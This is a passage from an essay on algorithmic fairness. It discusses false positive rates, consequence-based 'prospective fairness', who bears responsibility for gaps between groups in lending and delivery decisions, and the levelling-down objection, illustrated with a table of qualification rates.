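Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a false positive rate can improve while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose 1,000 defendants in a group would not reoffend and a court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. Prosecutors then start pursuing minor drug offences in that group, and the court releases 250 new low-risk defendants before trial, none of whom reoffends. The rate falls to 200 out of 1,250, or 16%, although more people now face prosecution.

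They accept that differences in reoffending reflect past discrimination, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences accurately. Their view of persisting gaps is therefore close to Hinsch's. However, they don't defend a common threshold in all circumstances, noting that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups.

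Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) rewrote the paper under the same title, moving further towards judging rules by their consequences. They consider a college that wants a diverse and well-prepared class, and show that several popular fairness criteria would give it less of both qualities than a policy designed around those goals could.

### Judging a policy by its effects

Zezulka and Genin think it often makes no sense to ask whether a predictor is fair without knowing how its predictions will be used. An employment service might give training to the people most likely to stay unemployed, or withhold it from them as hopeless cases. Someone wrongly classified as high-risk would get training under the first policy and miss out on it under the second. Equal false positive rates would therefore spread a benefit evenly across groups under the first policy and a harm under the second.

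They propose "prospective fairness", which means forecasting how a policy will change inequality in things that matter to people and comparing the forecast with the present, as they did in their Swiss simulations. They don't claim that any single measure of inequality is correct.

By this standard, we can't judge the lender in the opening example on its ten-year record alone. If every other workable rule would have left a gap of at least 30 points, the lender's rule did no harm. If another rule would have halved the gap with few drawbacks, the lender deserves some blame for not using it.

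Making that comparison over ten years would be difficult. Zezulka and Genin's principle extends to repeated decisions more easily than their forecasting method, which assumes that the policy doesn't change the characteristics of people who enter the system later. They admit that this is strictly false, but hope the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. A lender can't count on the effect being small, because each loan may change the credit score the lender sees next time.

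Judging rules only by their effects could also justify rejecting a qualified applicant today to narrow a gap between groups in twenty years. Hinsch's requirement that the burdens on individuals be proportionate would be a sensible limit, though he thinks philosophy can't determine exactly where the limit lies.

### Who should act?

In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. It said it based the choice on cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in an area it served. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, calls this unjust because it perpetuates existing inequalities. He asks how far Amazon is responsible for remedying centuries of injustice, and who gets to decide. He thinks the question belongs to democratic politics, because almost any answer could fit some definition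 of fairness.

Others leave more of the choice to the people who build and use these systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must choose explicitly between ethical trade-offs in each context. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates corrections to vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes choosing which parts of justice a metric captures as a political decision. That supports Narayanan's view, since a vendor has no special authority to make political choices for the public.

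Who should act on a gap can depend partly on its cause. A lender is the obvious party to act when its decisions sustain the gap, for example because it uses an outdated rule or treats accepted applicants differently. It has a weaker duty to make up for poor schools or inherited poverty, which it didn't create and can't fix alone. Governments can reduce these problems directly and spread the expense across taxpayers.

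A regulator has to act when a gap depends on what many firms do together. Hinsch points out that a woman rejected by one biased employer could easily find work elsewhere if other employers were fair, so the serious burden comes from meeting the same treatment nearly everywhere. Similarly, one lender can do little about a gap that a whole industry sustains, and if it invests in risky borrowers, its competitors may take them once they become profitable. A regulator can impose the same duty on every lender. But the government's failure to close a gap doesn't excuse a lender that knowingly widens it.

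### Equal but low qualification rates

A gap of zero meets the definition of long-term fairness even if hardly anyone is qualified. The groups with different transitions in the repeated-round model show why this is unsatisfactory:

| Lender's policy | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized Odds, error rates of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Equalized Odds, more generous rates of 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
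| Reject all of the better-off group, lend slightly less to the other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lend far more to the worse-off group | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Rejecting everyone in the better-off group closes the gap but leaves both groups less qualified than under either version of Equalized Odds. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Heidari and colleagues discuss an alternative, the max-min rule, which allows inequality when it makes the worst-off group better off. Under that rule, lending far more to the worse-off group ranks first. The more generous version of Equalized Odds ranks second, even though it has the largest gap in the table.

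The max-min rule gives no reason to object to some cases of levelling down. In the earlier example, where a test was more informative for one group, Equalized Odds could close the gap by lowering that group's qualification rate and leaving the other's unchanged. To count that as a loss, we have to care about everyone's qualifications, not only those of the worst-off group.

Equal but low qualification rates are easier to defend when people compete for a fixed number of places, because a higher rate in one group then reduces the other group's chances. In ordinary lending, it is hard to see who benefits when the rates become equal only because the higher one has fallen.
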